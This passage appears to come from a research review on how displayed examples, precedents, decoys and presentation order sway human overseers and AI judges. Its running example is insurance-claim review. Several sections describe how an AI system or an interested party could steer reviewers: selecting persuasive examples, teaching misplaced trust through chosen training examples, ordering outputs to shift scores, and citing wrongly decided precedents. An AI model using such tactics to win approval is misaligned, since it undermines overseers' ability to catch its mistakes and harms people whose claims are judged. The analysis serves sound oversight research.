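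The evidence behind the table is thin. Chen and colleagues didn't assign the records at random, so cases with two failures may have been easier to judge correctly for other reasons. Most participants knew machine learning well, they were thinking aloud, and they had already judged each case once. No group saw the AI's prediction without an explanation, so the study can't separate the benefit of the examples from the benefit of the prediction itself. Chen and colleagues call their numerical analysis exploratory and advise readers to look at the trends.

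### Why examples help in some studies and do harm in others

Whether examples make people accept wrong outputs depends partly on whether they can tell a good match from a bad one. Nguyen and colleagues used the same classifier and retrieval rule for everyday photographs and for dogs, but seeing the neighbours made participants more accurate on the photographs and less accurate on the dogs. This is probably because the neighbours of a mislabelled dog often belonged to a breed that looks almost identical to the true one, such as a mountain dog beside a Gordon setter. Most participants could not spot the mismatch, though an expert might have.

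Neighbours can mislead people even on familiar material, as they did in the baseball experiment. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen also tested people on everyday photographs. Those who saw neighbours were right 75.8% of the time and those who saw none 81.6%, the reverse of the 2021 result. They point out that their groups saw different images, which may explain the reversal, but the case for neighbours on familiar material is still less secure than the earlier experiment suggested.

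A second influence is what the display reveals about the AI's failures. Chen and colleagues compare their result with an earlier study by Wang and Yin, who found that examples did less than feature scores to help people rely on an AI appropriately. Wang and Yin used only examples that the AI got right, so their participants never saw it fail on two similar cases. Chen and colleagues think this may be why the examples did so little. Seeing that the AI was wrong about two similar people is also easier to use than a visual mismatch, because it requires no knowledge of salaries. The five participants who had done worst on their own improved with examples, from 43.8% to 52.5%, though five people are too few to establish much.

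The nurse's screen is closer to the version without failures. It shows the insurer's decision on each old claim but not whether that decision was correct. If it showed that one of the three patients had appealed and won, the nurse would have a reason to check the new refusal more carefully.

Displays can also help people see why the software treats two cases as similar. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen tested a classifier that compares small patches of the bird photographs. One group saw five plain photographs as examples, and another saw the same kind of examples with boxes around the matching patches. The boxes raised people's accuracy from 65.7% to 69.7%. Judging by the overall figures, the boxes cut acceptance of wrong labels from about 61% to 47%, and of right labels from about 93% to 86%. People became more sceptical in general, but acceptance fell about twice as much for wrong labels. Some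 of the boxes fell on background or other uninformative parts of the picture, which may have made people doubt the match.

The mix of right and wrong outputs in a test also affects whether examples seem to help. In a 2021 study by Nguyen and colleagues, two thirds of the labels were wrong, partly because the researchers included images they had altered to fool the classifier. On that mix, showing people neighbours lowered their accuracy on dogs. When the researchers left out the altered images and weighted the rest to match how often each kind occurs in practice, people shown neighbours reached 82.9% accuracy on dogs, higher than with any other kind of explanation and higher than the classifier alone (81.1%).

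The bird figures show how that can happen. Suppose people had to check 1,000 labels, of which 100 were wrong, and behaved as they did in the experiment. Without neighbours, they would accept 59 wrong labels and reject 91 right ones, making 150 mistakes. With neighbours, they would accept 67 wrong labels and reject 33 right ones, making 100. Overall accuracy would improve because the total number of mistakes fell by a third, but it would hide the fact that reviewers were accepting more of the wrong labels they were there to catch.

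If most of the refusals from an insurer's AI system were sound, showing nurses similar past claims might improve their overall accuracy but also leave more patients with valid claims without treatment.

### Evidence from language models

The support for a language model's output is often documents or quoted passages with a prose explanation. Recent experiments on this kind of support tend to change several things at once or give everyone the same evidence, so they are less informative about examples than the experiments on pictures.

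Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, asked more than 200 people how much they trusted AI answers. Some answers were right, while others were wrong and came with explanations designed to make them convincing. When people said they had relied on the explanation, their average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all the tasks, people trusted right answers about 0.37 points more than wrong ones.

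The near-tie is less alarming than it looks. People who spotted a mistake from their own knowledge would probably not have said they relied on the explanation, so the comparison leaves many of them out. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of examples, because the explanations differed in wording, tone and layout as well as in whether they used examples.

*Show me the evidence*, the fact-checking study, asked 208 people to each judge a language model's verdicts on eight claims. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Two documents the model had used were available on the same screen, and participants could either use the verdict or do more research. They used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. Some participants were also given a prose explanation of the verdict or of the model's uncertainty, but neither significantly changed how often they used the verdicts.

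People accepted few of the wrong verdicts, compared with 67% of the wrong bird labels shown with neighbours. We can't tell whether the documents made the difference, because every participant had access to them. Turning down a verdict was also unusually easy, because participants could ask for more research without saying that the model was wrong or doing the research themselves.

The study does show that people will read evidence when it is close at hand. 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas in earlier studies that used links to outside sources, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on them. Prose explanations seem to have replaced some of this reading, since people opened a smaller share of the documents when they had an explanation.

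In one of those earlier studies, people relied less on wrong answers when the answers listed sources, even though they seldom opened the sources. The researchers had checked beforehand that the sources contained correct information. A model defending a wrong answer might instead choose sources that seem to support it, and readers who don't open the links would be unlikely to notice.

People who open the evidence may still judge it badly. *Show me the evidence* removed the names of the sources, so participants looked for other signs of quality, including writing style, format and above all statistics. One participant usually sided with the AI if the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although nothing on the screen showed whether a source was respectable.

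## How much depends on which examples are chosen?

Liu and colleagues ran the most thorough test of how much the choice of examples matters. They recruited people online to classify photographs as butterflies or moths, and chest X-rays as normal or showing pneumonia. Beside each image, people saw one example from each class, but not the model's prediction.

As before, the neutral rule picked the nearest case from each class, and the persuasive rule picked the nearest case with the predicted label and the furthest case with the other label. A comparison group saw a random case from each class.

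The researchers also measured "nearest" in two ways. One measure came from an ordinary classifier trained only to tell the two classes apart. The other came from a classifier that had also learned from people's judgements of which of two images looked more like a third, with 4,000 judgements for the insects and 2,000 for the X-rays. The table gives people's accuracy with each combination.

| Selection rule | Similarity measure | Butterflies and moths | Chest X-rays |
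|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Trained on human judgements too | 95.3% | 79.1% |
| Neutral | Ordinary classifier | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Persuasive | Trained on human judgements too | 97.8% | 90.0% |
| Persuasive | Ordinary classifier | 79.5% | 77.0% |
| Random | None | 77.5% | 65.9% |

Everyone saw two examples per image, yet accuracy varied by 37 percentage points on the insects and 26 on the X-rays. No group worked without examples, so the experiment can't show whether any of these displays was better than showing no examples.

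The similarity measure mattered at least as much as the rule. Under the neutral rule, switching to the measure trained on human judgements raised accuracy by 35 points on the insects and 15 on the X-rays. Switching from the neutral rule to the persuasive one raised it by between 2.5 and 19 points, depending on the task and the measure. The neutral rule also produced the worst result in the table when it used the ordinary classifier's measure, with people sorting the insects 17 points less accurately than with random examples. An auditor who checked that each display included the nearest case from each class would have approved those displays.

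When 30 people compared the nearest same-class insects chosen using each of the two measures, they judged the one from the human-trained measure closer only 53% of the time. Most of the gap in accuracy therefore probably came from the example from the other class.

### Why the persuasive rule raised accuracy

The rule designed to persuade people made them more accurate because the model was right about 97% of the time on both tasks. When the model correctly identified a butterfly, the rule showed a butterfly much like the one in the photograph and a very different moth, which made the right answer easy to pick. When the model mistook a butterfly for a moth, the same rule would show the moth most similar to the photographed butterfly and the butterfly least similar to it.

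Liu and colleagues' accuracy figures combine the model's right and wrong predictions, so they don't show how people did when the model was wrong. The researchers also had very few mistakes to study. They used 40 of their 200 insect photographs for testing, so 97.5% accuracy means one mistake.

In the same paper, Liu and colleagues ran a simulation using pictures of two fictional insects whose species depended on the size of the head and body. The simulated viewer judged likeness only by tail length and texture, which had nothing to do with the species. When the similarity measure was trained on this viewer's own judgements, the viewer picked the right species 76% of the time under the neutral rule and 100% under the persuasive one.

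This viewer ignored every feature that determined the species, and so could not have used the persuasive examples as evidence about the insect. The examples must have worked by passing on the model's prediction. The model made no mistakes on these pictures, but if it had, the viewer would presumably have repeated them.

On the butterflies and moths, real people with the most effective persuasive display reached 97.8% accuracy without ever seeing a prediction. That almost exactly matched the ordinary classifier's own accuracy, even though people can see the relevant features and so should be harder to lead. On the X-rays they reached 90%. If they followed the display equally often when the model was right and when it was wrong, they must have followed it about 92% of the time. Following a model that was right on only 70% of X-rays equally often would have given them an accuracy of about 67%,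 roughly what people managed with random examples.

### One class or several

Liu and colleagues asked people to choose a label themselves, while an overseer usually has to accept or reject a label that a model has already chosen. In *PCNN*'s bird experiment, Nguyen and colleagues tested the second task by having 60 people each check 30 labels from a set in which half were wrong. Of these people, 33 saw five example photographs of the predicted species, and the other 27 saw one photograph of each of the five most likely species.

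People who saw examples from five species were ten points more accurate overall than people who saw examples from one. They rejected 49% of the wrong labels, up from 22%, but accepted only 80% of the right ones, down from 91%. So people grew more sceptical in general, but acceptance fell more for wrong labels (27 points) than for right ones (11 points).

One of the birds in the paper is a Caspian tern. A person who sees a photograph of a tern beside photographs of five Caspian terns may notice that they all look alike and accept the label, without knowing that other tern species look much the same. The five photographs are accurate and relevant, but they don't show what else the bird might be.

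The benefit of showing several species depends on how often the classifier is wrong. On the full set of test photographs, it was right 88.6% of the time. Suppose people checked 1,000 of its labels, of which 114 were wrong, and behaved as they did in the experiment. With examples from one species, they would accept 89 wrong labels and reject 80 right ones. With five species, they would accept 58 wrong labels and reject 179 right ones, so their accuracy would fall from 83% to 76%. Showing five species instead of one would improve accuracy only if more than about 29% of the labels were wrong.

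Whether the change is worthwhile therefore depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The five-species display would catch 31 more wrong labels and raise 99 more false alarms, or about three for each extra catch. An insurer could probably accept that if a false alarm only meant that a second nurse looked at a sound refusal, but would be less willing if it meant overturning the refusal and paying the claim.

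The five-species display also relied on the classifier to rank the alternatives, which worked because an accurate bird classifier tends to put similar species near the top. To get its label accepted, a system could instead rank four species that look nothing like the bird second to fifth. The display would then work much like Liu and colleagues' persuasive rule.

### Close matches or typical cases

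The choice of examples can matter even when all of them carry the predicted label. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) returned to the Kannada numerals that English speakers had found hard to check. They gave 98 people 36 numerals, half of them wrongly labelled, and showed three examples of the predicted numeral with each. One group saw ordinary nearest neighbours, while the other saw examples that looked more typical of the numeral.

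To find these, Ford and Keane made an average image of each numeral by taking the median value of every pixel across the training images. They then worked out which parts of the image mattered most to the classifier, and picked the three training images closest to the average in those parts. These examples looked less like the numeral under review than the nearest neighbours did, and more like the standard form.

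People who saw typical examples rated wrong labels 2.49 out of 5 for correctness, while people who saw nearest neighbours rated them 2.83. The two groups rated right labels almost the same (4.33 and 4.35). The group that saw typical examples also judged more labels correctly overall, 70% against 65%, and took about 13 seconds per numeral instead of 16.

A likely reason is that handwriting varies so much that a large training set will contain some odd version of almost any numeral. The network in the earlier digit experiment could therefore support its mistake about a 6 with 0s that looked like 6s. A typical 0 would have made the mismatch easier to see. In the physiotherapy case, the insurer might usually refuse further sessions to patients who can already walk normally. A nurse who saw three of these refusals might notice that the present patient still can't bend the knee. But the three most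 similar refusals could include unusual ones, where the patient couldn't bend the knee either and the insurer refused for another reason.

People rated the two kinds of example equally helpful and trusted the system equally in both groups. An insurer that asked its nurses whether the examples helped would not learn which kind left more mistakes unnoticed. The advantage of typical examples was fairly small, though, and Ford and Keane tested them only on clean, centred numerals. Typical cases may be less useful where a class has no single standard form, as with claims that an insurer can refuse for many reasons.

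### Examples that teach people when to trust an AI

An overseer may also see examples long before the decision they affect. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag used examples in a training session to teach people when to rely on an AI and when to rely on themselves.

The selection rule uses a simple model of the learner, which assumes that people who see the AI succeed or fail on one question will expect the same on similar questions. An algorithm then builds the lesson by repeatedly adding the example that would most improve this modeled learner's decisions about when to use the AI.

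The researchers tested the method on questions about Wikipedia passages, with a simulated AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. After each of nine teaching questions, people saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and two related questions that showed where the lesson applied. They then wrote down a rule for themselves. In the test that followed, they answered 15 questions and could hand any of them to the AI without seeing its answer.

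The 50 people who had this training scored 58.2 out of 100 on how closely the final answers matched the correct ones. Another 50, who had no training but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it, scored 57.6. Training made people better at knowing when to answer for themselves (they scored 67.6 on those questions, against 57.6 for the untrained group), but they did worse on the questions they handed to the AI (50.7 against 57.8).

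Only half of the trained group wrote down the right lessons, for example, that the AI was good at one topic and bad at another. That half scored 62.8, while the other half scored 53.5. Some of that gap may reflect ability or effort, since people who work out the right rule may also be better at answering questions.

Another group of 50 trained on examples chosen by a different algorithm, and only 14 of them learned the right lessons. That group also went without the related questions and some other help, so the result can't be credited to the choice of examples alone. A simulation with image recognition isolates the choice better. Four examples chosen by Mozannar and colleagues' algorithm raised a simulated learner's accuracy from 91.0% to 96.3%, while four chosen only to cover the range of images raised it to 94.6%. With 14 examples, both methods reached 96.5%, so the choice mattered more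 when the learner saw only four.

The same method could teach people to trust an untrustworthy AI. Mozannar and colleagues warn that someone who fabricated the AI's answers during training could make people learn "any desired rejector", meaning any rule for when to rely on the AI. They believe their approach gives a fair overview if nobody manipulates the data.

That may be true of their selection rule, but a dishonest teacher could mislead people without fabricating anything. In their experiment, the AI was perfect on several topics and always failed on others. A teacher could take all nine examples from the topics it got right, and people would have no reason to suspect the failures. The teacher could even use the same algorithm, changing its goal from making good decisions to handing over as many questions as possible to the AI. The researchers didn't test this. Choosing examples this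 way could do more damage than a misleading display beside a single claim, because a nurse who had learned to trust the system on knee operations might stop checking those claims closely.

### Weak comparators and contrast

Comparators can differ in quality as well as in similarity. A mediocre answer may look good beside a terrible one. Psychologists call this a contrast effect, because the judgement moves away from the comparator. They also find the opposite effect, assimilation, where the judgement moves towards the comparator.

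When an overseer only has to say which of two outputs is better, an output that would fail on its own can still win if the other is worse. This matters because developers often train language models on such choices.

Overseers have good reasons to compare examples in pairs. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators judged aesthetic quality both by scoring items one at a time and by comparing them in pairs. Individual annotators' average scores for single items ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, and the share of their scores at the two ends of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. They agreed more closely when they compared pairs. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also found large differences between individuals when eight people scored captions one at a time, although their average scores were reasonable. Showing everyone the same comparison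 item gives them a common reference point, but it also lets whoever chooses that item influence their judgments.

People can favor one option when they judge two together and the other when they judge each separately. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether human feedback reflects real preferences, cites Lichtenstein and Slovic's (1971) finding that people may choose A over B yet rate B higher. The 1971 study did not involve AI outputs.

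An analysis by Ghafouri and colleagues suggests that ratings of single outputs leave plenty of room for outside influence. In one dataset of human ratings of AI replies, they found 683 cases where the same person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In a fifth of these cases, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers didn't vary what people saw beside each reply, so their results show that the ratings were unstable, but not that seeing another example changed them.

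### Decoys

Adding a weak option can also change which of two other options people choose. Suppose a nurse has to choose between two AI summaries of a medical file. Summary A is thorough but long, and summary B is short but leaves some things out. Now add summary C, which leaves out more than B and is slightly longer, though still shorter than A. Nobody should choose C, since B is better in both respects. But C may make B more attractive, because B is clearly better than C, while A is more thorough than C but also longer.

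*Instructed to Bias* (2023) describes the standard test for the decoy effect, which Huber and colleagues introduced in 1982. One group chooses between two comparable options, A and B. Another group chooses among A, B and a decoy, C, which is worse than A but not clearly worse than B. If more people choose A when C is present, their choice can't come from a fixed ranking of the options, since adding C changes nothing about A or B.

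According to *Quantum Operation of Affective Artificial Intelligence* (2023), researchers have found the decoy effect with cars, microwave ovens, apartments and many other goods. Its reliability is still disputed. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites studies of decoys in people's choices between job finalists, but also a paper that challenges the effect's robustness and usefulness.

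No study in this literature seems to have run a decoy test on people judging AI outputs. Researchers have tested AI systems as the choosers, and *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) found that every kind of option it added shifted one model's odds. For human overseers, the evidence comes from studies of consumer goods and similar choices. Those studies usually describe the options by a few simple attributes, such as price and quality, so it is easy to see that one option beats another. Two long summaries are harder to compare, so the decoy effect could well be weaker for them.

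### The order in which people see outputs

Order effects are the only context effects that have been tested fairly directly on AI outputs, and the result goes against the idea that an output gets a better rating when shown with a weaker one. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) analysed ratings of Spanish-to-English machine translations. Workers scored 100 sentences in a row on a 100-point scale, and at least 15 workers scored each set in the same order.

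Translations scored 0.18 standard deviations lower after a bad translation than after a good one, the opposite of what a contrast effect would produce. Averaging the scores of 15 workers only reduced the gap to 0.12, because all of them had seen the sentences in the same order. Adding reviewers therefore does little to remove the effect unless each reviewer gets a different order.

The previous sentence influenced workers who failed the quality checks much more than those who passed. Among those who passed, the influence also faded with practice, and by the last third of the set it was about a third as strong as in the first third. Mathur and colleagues suggest that people need time to settle on how to use the scale. An overseer who checks only a few outputs may never reach that point.

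In two other tasks, the effect was reversed. Workers judging whether one sentence followed from another, or which of two events came first, were less likely to repeat their previous answer. This could be contrast, or it could be the gambler's fallacy, in which people expect a "yes" after a run of "no" answers. Mathur and colleagues cite earlier evidence of the fallacy among asylum judges and loan officers. A nurse who has just confirmed several refusals in a row might likewise feel that the next one should be overturned.

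Similarly, an annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025) felt that, after several opinionated texts in a row, they might have started looking for signs of objectivity and rated the next texts as more objective than they otherwise would have. This is one person's recollection, and the texts came from news sites and other web pages.

Mathur and colleagues point out that someone could inflate a translation system's score by always placing its output right after a good translation, or deflate it by placing the output after a bad one. They estimate that the difference in scores is large enough to change how systems rank. A system that tried to raise its score by placing its work after a bad translation would therefore have lowered it. To exploit the order, the system would first need to find out whether a good example raises or lowers the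 next score on that task, for instance by comparing its past scores with what the reviewers had seen just before.

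## Do precedents sway human and AI judges?

A precedent's facts and its recorded decision could each influence a new decision, and in some language models the two push in opposite directions.

### Judges who passed over the precedent

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a military leader of aiding war crimes by supporting the army that committed them. The appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that he had specifically directed his support towards the crimes.

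Half of the judges received an earlier appeal decision that held it did not, and therefore supported the conviction. The others received one that held it did. Both were real decisions of the tribunal's appeals chamber. Spamann and Klöhn also varied the defendant. Some judges read about a man who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, and others read about a man who showed no remorse and publicly ridiculed the tribunal.

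The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions. The defendant's character, which was supposed to be legally irrelevant, had a large effect, with the rates at which judges upheld the two men's convictions differing by 45%. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. The judges' written reasons would have misled anyone who relied on them, because they discussed the precedent and never mentioned the defendant's character.

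A study of only 31 judges could have missed a moderate effect of precedent. But Spamann et al. (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, tested 299 judges from seven countries on a similar appeal and could barely detect an effect, which they estimated was smaller than that of irrelevant facts about the defendant. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found at best weak evidence that the law influenced their decisions. They found no sign that sympathy did either, so the weak influence of law is the more consistent result across these experiments. Holste and Spamann (2023), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, call the law's influence "puzzlingly weak" and note that few experiments have tested it directly.

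*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared the judges with 91 students from elite US law schools. Unlike the judges, the students followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character.

It isn't obvious whether an insurer's nurse would behave more like the judges or the students. A legal precedent also differs from the nurse's three past claims, because it settles a point of law, possibly in a way the judge disagrees with, while the claims seem to show what the insurer normally does.

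Judges may still depend on whichever precedents are easy to find. *A Randomized Field Experiment on Wikipedia's Influence on Judges' Legal Reasoning* (2022) found that when law students wrote Wikipedia articles about decided cases, judges cited those cases more often, and the articles influenced the wording of their opinions. The articles may not have changed who won, since the judges in the laboratory also wrote about a precedent that had no detectable effect on their decisions.

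### The same appeal before a language model

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the tribunal case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already old when the study appeared in a journal. The model decided each of the four combinations of precedent and defendant 25 times. The trial judgment and the precedents were too long to include with the other materials, so the model worked from its own summaries of them.

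GPT-4o upheld 98% of convictions (49 of 50) when the precedent supported conviction, and its rate was about 22 percentage points lower when the precedent didn't. The defendant's character made no significant difference to its decisions. When the precedent supported convicting the sympathetic defendant, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while the human judges did so 40% of the time.

Posner and Saran doubt that this makes GPT-4o the better judge, since the law students decided in much the same way. But it does make GPT-4o easier to steer with precedents. Both precedents were real, so someone who chose which one to show the model could have changed about one ruling in five without saying anything false. This would have had little effect on the federal judges, although a sympathetic life story might have swayed them.

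Most newer models also followed the precedent. Posner and Saran ran the experiment 14 more times with six other models, varying how random the models' answers were. The precedent had the expected effect in 13 of these runs. In the other run, GPT-4.1 tended to decide against the precedent, though it followed the precedent at a different randomness setting.

A model's explanation can be as misleading as a judge's. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that real judges take sympathy into account, the sympathetic defendant did no better, but the effect of precedent on its decisions disappeared. GPT-4o still cited precedent in 89% of its explanations.

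### When past cases bring decisions closer to a community's own

One good reason to show people past cases is to help them decide as their community would. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tested this on two tasks. In one, members of three Reddit communities decided whether to keep or remove comments. In the other, people from two demographic groups rated how toxic social media posts were. A decision counted as accurate if it matched the one already on record for that community or group.

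Some participants worked from written rules. Others saw the 15 past cases most similar to the new one and marked those that applied to it. The marked cases then automatically determined the final decision. In four of the five groups, these decisions were 16 to 23 percentage points more accurate than decisions based on rules. Language models following the same steps improved by 21 to 33 points, also in four groups.

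Participants who had marked the cases also said what they would decide if they were free to depart from them. In the four groups that had improved, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on rules. Most of the benefit therefore came from having to follow the cases rather than from seeing them. The fifth group, a Reddit community that judges personal disputes, showed the reverse pattern. Its members' free decisions were 20 points more accurate than rule-based ones, but their decisions were not significantly more accurate when they had to follow the cases.

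A binding procedure also gives more power to whoever retrieves the cases. If an insurer made its nurses follow the claims they marked as relevant, and all the claims on the screen were refusals, a nurse could only refuse the new claim or say that none of the earlier ones applied. In their experiment, Chen and Zhang drew the pool at random from the community's past decisions and used a similarity measure to pick cases from it, so no interested party chose them. They also found that accuracy became unpredictable when the procedure used only one or three cases, and the nurse sees three.

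Past cases can change a reviewer's decisions without improving them. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested two models, Jev and Laya, that read text but return a choice or a probability instead of writing an answer. Seeing similar posts that had already been moderated generally helped Jev distinguish harmful posts from harmless ones. These examples often changed only how many posts Laya flagged.

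### Separating the decision from the facts

In most archives, strong claims tended to succeed and weak ones to fail, so it is hard to tell whether a reviewer is responding to the facts of a past case or to its outcome. Yao and colleagues varied the facts and the outcomes separately.

They started with 310 invented requests under nine real policies, including Airbnb's refund rules, Apple's warranty and US tax penalty relief. They kept 65 close calls, which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had approved in between a quarter and three quarters of trial decisions. For each request, they wrote three near-copies whose facts called for approval and three whose facts called for denial. DeepSeek then decided each request with one of these sets of three shown alongside it. The near-copies in the set were all marked APPROVE, all marked DENY, or all left unmarked.

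One request came from an Airbnb guest whose hot water ran out after about ten minutes of showering. The policy covers an advertised amenity that doesn't work but excludes minor inconveniences. With no past cases, DeepSeek approved the refund in three of six attempts. It was then given three past cases, all weak claims about the same stay: a shower head that sprayed slightly to one side, hot water that ran out because the guests left the tap running for an hour, and a complaint made without evidence three weeks after checkout. DeepSeek never approved the refund when these claims were labeled DENY, but approved it all six times when they were labeled APPROVE.

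Across the 65 requests, switching the labels from DENY to APPROVE raised approvals by 39.1 percentage points. The table shows DeepSeek's approval rate in each condition. Without past cases, it was 51.5%.

| Facts of the three past cases | Marked DENY | Unmarked | Marked APPROVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called for denial | 32.1% | 58.5% | 76.7% |
| Called for approval | 6.4% | 34.6% | 40.0% |

When the labels matched the facts, DeepSeek approved 40.0% of requests shown with rightly approved cases and 32.1% of those shown with rightly denied ones. The gap was only eight points because DeepSeek moved towards the labels and away from the facts, so the two effects mostly cancelled out. When the labels contradicted the facts, the effects added up and the gap was 70 points.

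Someone who wanted to steer DeepSeek would therefore look for wrong decisions in the archive. To get a refusal confirmed, the best precedents would be strong claims that the insurer had wrongly refused. These cases would be real and the insurer's decisions accurately recorded, and any large archive probably contains a few.

Mistakes in the recorded decisions can also do harm when nobody deliberately selects them. When a keyword search chose the cases, reversing every recorded decision in the pool moved DeepSeek's decisions 25 points towards the wrong labels. The shift was still 16 points when the pool held no near-copies of the request being decided.

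Instructions only partly reduced the label effect. In a separate run, telling DeepSeek that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria decide reduced the effect from 39.0 points with no warning to 21.8. Telling it not to rely on past decisions at all reduced the effect to 29.1, and the difference between the two instructions could be due to chance. Letting DeepSeek reason before answering also reduced the effect on a set of invented policies, from 55.1 points to 37.5, but it remained large.

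### Strong past cases, fewer approvals

DeepSeek was less likely to approve a refund when the past claims it saw were strong than when they were weak. When it saw the three weak hot-water claims without labels, it approved the refund all six times. It then saw three strong claims: a host's cancellation the day before check-in, a whole winter stay without hot water, and a stay with no running water at all. Alongside those, it never approved the refund, and it called ten minutes of hot water a minor inconvenience.

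Yao and colleagues repeated the experiment on three Claude and three GPT models. They also wrote a second set of near-copies that differed from the request only on the disputed rule, because the strong cases in the first set often qualified under a different rule, as the cancelled booking did. The table shows the change in approvals for each set, in percentage points.

| Model | Labels changed from DENY to APPROVE (first set, second set) | Unlabelled facts changed from weak to strong (first set, second set) |
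|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2, +31.3 | −22.1, −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0, +23.1 | −27.2, −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4, −3.6 | −19.0, −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3, +36.4 | −19.5, −30.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8, +2.3 | −12.8, −25.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1, −7.9 | −27.2, −41.0 |

Labels clearly influenced Haiku, Sonnet and Luna. Yao and colleagues detected no positive label effect in Opus or Sol, the largest models in their families. With the second set, Sol moved slightly away from the labels. But strong facts lowered approvals in all six models, by 13 to 41 points, and most in Opus and Sol.

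Yao and colleagues offer two explanations. The first, which they call discriminative inference, is that the model uses the strong cases to infer what the new request lacks. If guests who had no hot water at all got a refund, the model counts this guest's ten minutes of hot water against the claim, even if the policy doesn't require a total failure. The second is a contrast bias, like the contrast effects psychologists find in people, in which a problem must be worse to count as serious after the model has seen a few disastrous holidays.

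The results fit both explanations. Yao and colleagues found that DeepSeek's approvals fell by about 25 points both for requests that human annotators would approve and for requests they would deny. The remedy could depend on which explanation is right. Spelling out the decisive facts in the prompt might help a model that draws the wrong inference, but it might do little if the other cases have raised the bar for approval.

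When DeepSeek saw near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the facts still moved its approvals by 17 points, but the label effect dropped to about 6 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Someone using facts to steer DeepSeek therefore wouldn't need examples that closely match the request it is judging.

All of these figures come from requests that were close calls for DeepSeek. Clear-cut requests would probably leave less room for influence. The researchers also wrote the near-copies themselves, with help from an AI assistant, and a real archive may not contain three cases so similar to the one under review.

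### Example verdicts, stray passages and records of checking

An AI judge's prompt often includes example verdicts to show it how to judge. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested how much the balance of these examples matters. They had Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, accept or reject answers to questions about videos. They changed the four examples in the prompt while keeping the answers the same.

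When three of the four examples were acceptances, the AI judge accepted 86% of answers on one test, compared with 56.5% for human annotators, and 83% on the other, compared with 63.5%. When three of the four were rejections, its acceptance rate stayed within two percentage points of the human rate. Ahmad and colleagues think the model already had a bias towards accepting, which examples of acceptance increased and examples of rejection mostly offset.

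The result comes from only one set of examples in which most verdicts were "accept", and that set also contained a different mix of question types. If it holds, a developer could make a system look better by showing its judge three successes and one failure, all of them real. Many developers may do this without meaning to, since people usually pick good answers to illustrate a task.

Llama's examples had a large effect even though they concerned other videos, whereas labels on loosely related cases had little effect on DeepSeek. The two models differ in many ways, but the role of the examples may also matter. Llama learned how to give verdicts from its examples, while DeepSeek had a written policy to apply, with the past cases only as a supplement.

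Text can influence a model's decision even when it contains no verdict. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, asked eight models to choose between a more and a less cautious option in 24 everyday workplace decisions. Some prompts included a passage about failures, such as defects or delays, and others included a passage about successes. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the less cautious option about half the time with no passage and less than 1% of the time with a passage about failures. Claude Opus 4.7 chose it 41% of the time with no passage, about 1% with a passage about failures and 83% with a passage about successes.

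Those decisions had no single right answer, and a story about defects might be a fair reason for an extra check. The influence was harder to justify in another of their tests, where five openly available models had to pick the cheapest product that met a list of requirements, so each task had one correct answer. Reviews of the wrong product's packaging or appearance made the models more likely to choose it, by about 19 points when the reviews were favourable and 17 points when they were critical.

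Zheng and colleagues also told the models to think critically, which cut the effect of the failure stories by about 37% but slightly increased the effect of the success stories. Letting one model, Qwen3-32B, reason before answering made it more sensitive to the passages, whereas reasoning had made DeepSeek less sensitive to labels.

A record of how the work was done had a different effect. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five AI overseers checked restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements. Half of the recommendations broke one requirement. Some recommendations came with no record of how the system had reached them, and others came with records of increasing detail. The most detailed records included a claim that the system had specifically rechecked the requirement the restaurant failed to meet.

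The overseers caught at least 99% of the mistakes on average, regardless of the claims in the record. But the more detailed records raised the share of correct recommendations they rejected from 39% to 60%, and from 58% to 96% for Qwen3-next-80b.

The most common reason the overseers gave was that they couldn't tell which restaurant a customer review described. Naming the restaurant beside each review removed that complaint and reduced wrongful rejections, but in three of the five models, wrongful rejections still rose as the records became more detailed. A system that describes its own diligence to win approval could therefore end up with more wrongful rejections. But the overseers were always shown the review that exposed each mistake, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the system left it out.

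### Why a larger model is not simply a safer judge

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did not, on average, copy the recorded decisions, and mistakes in the archive did little to move them towards the wrong labels. On their own, these label results might suggest that an insurer should use the largest model available.

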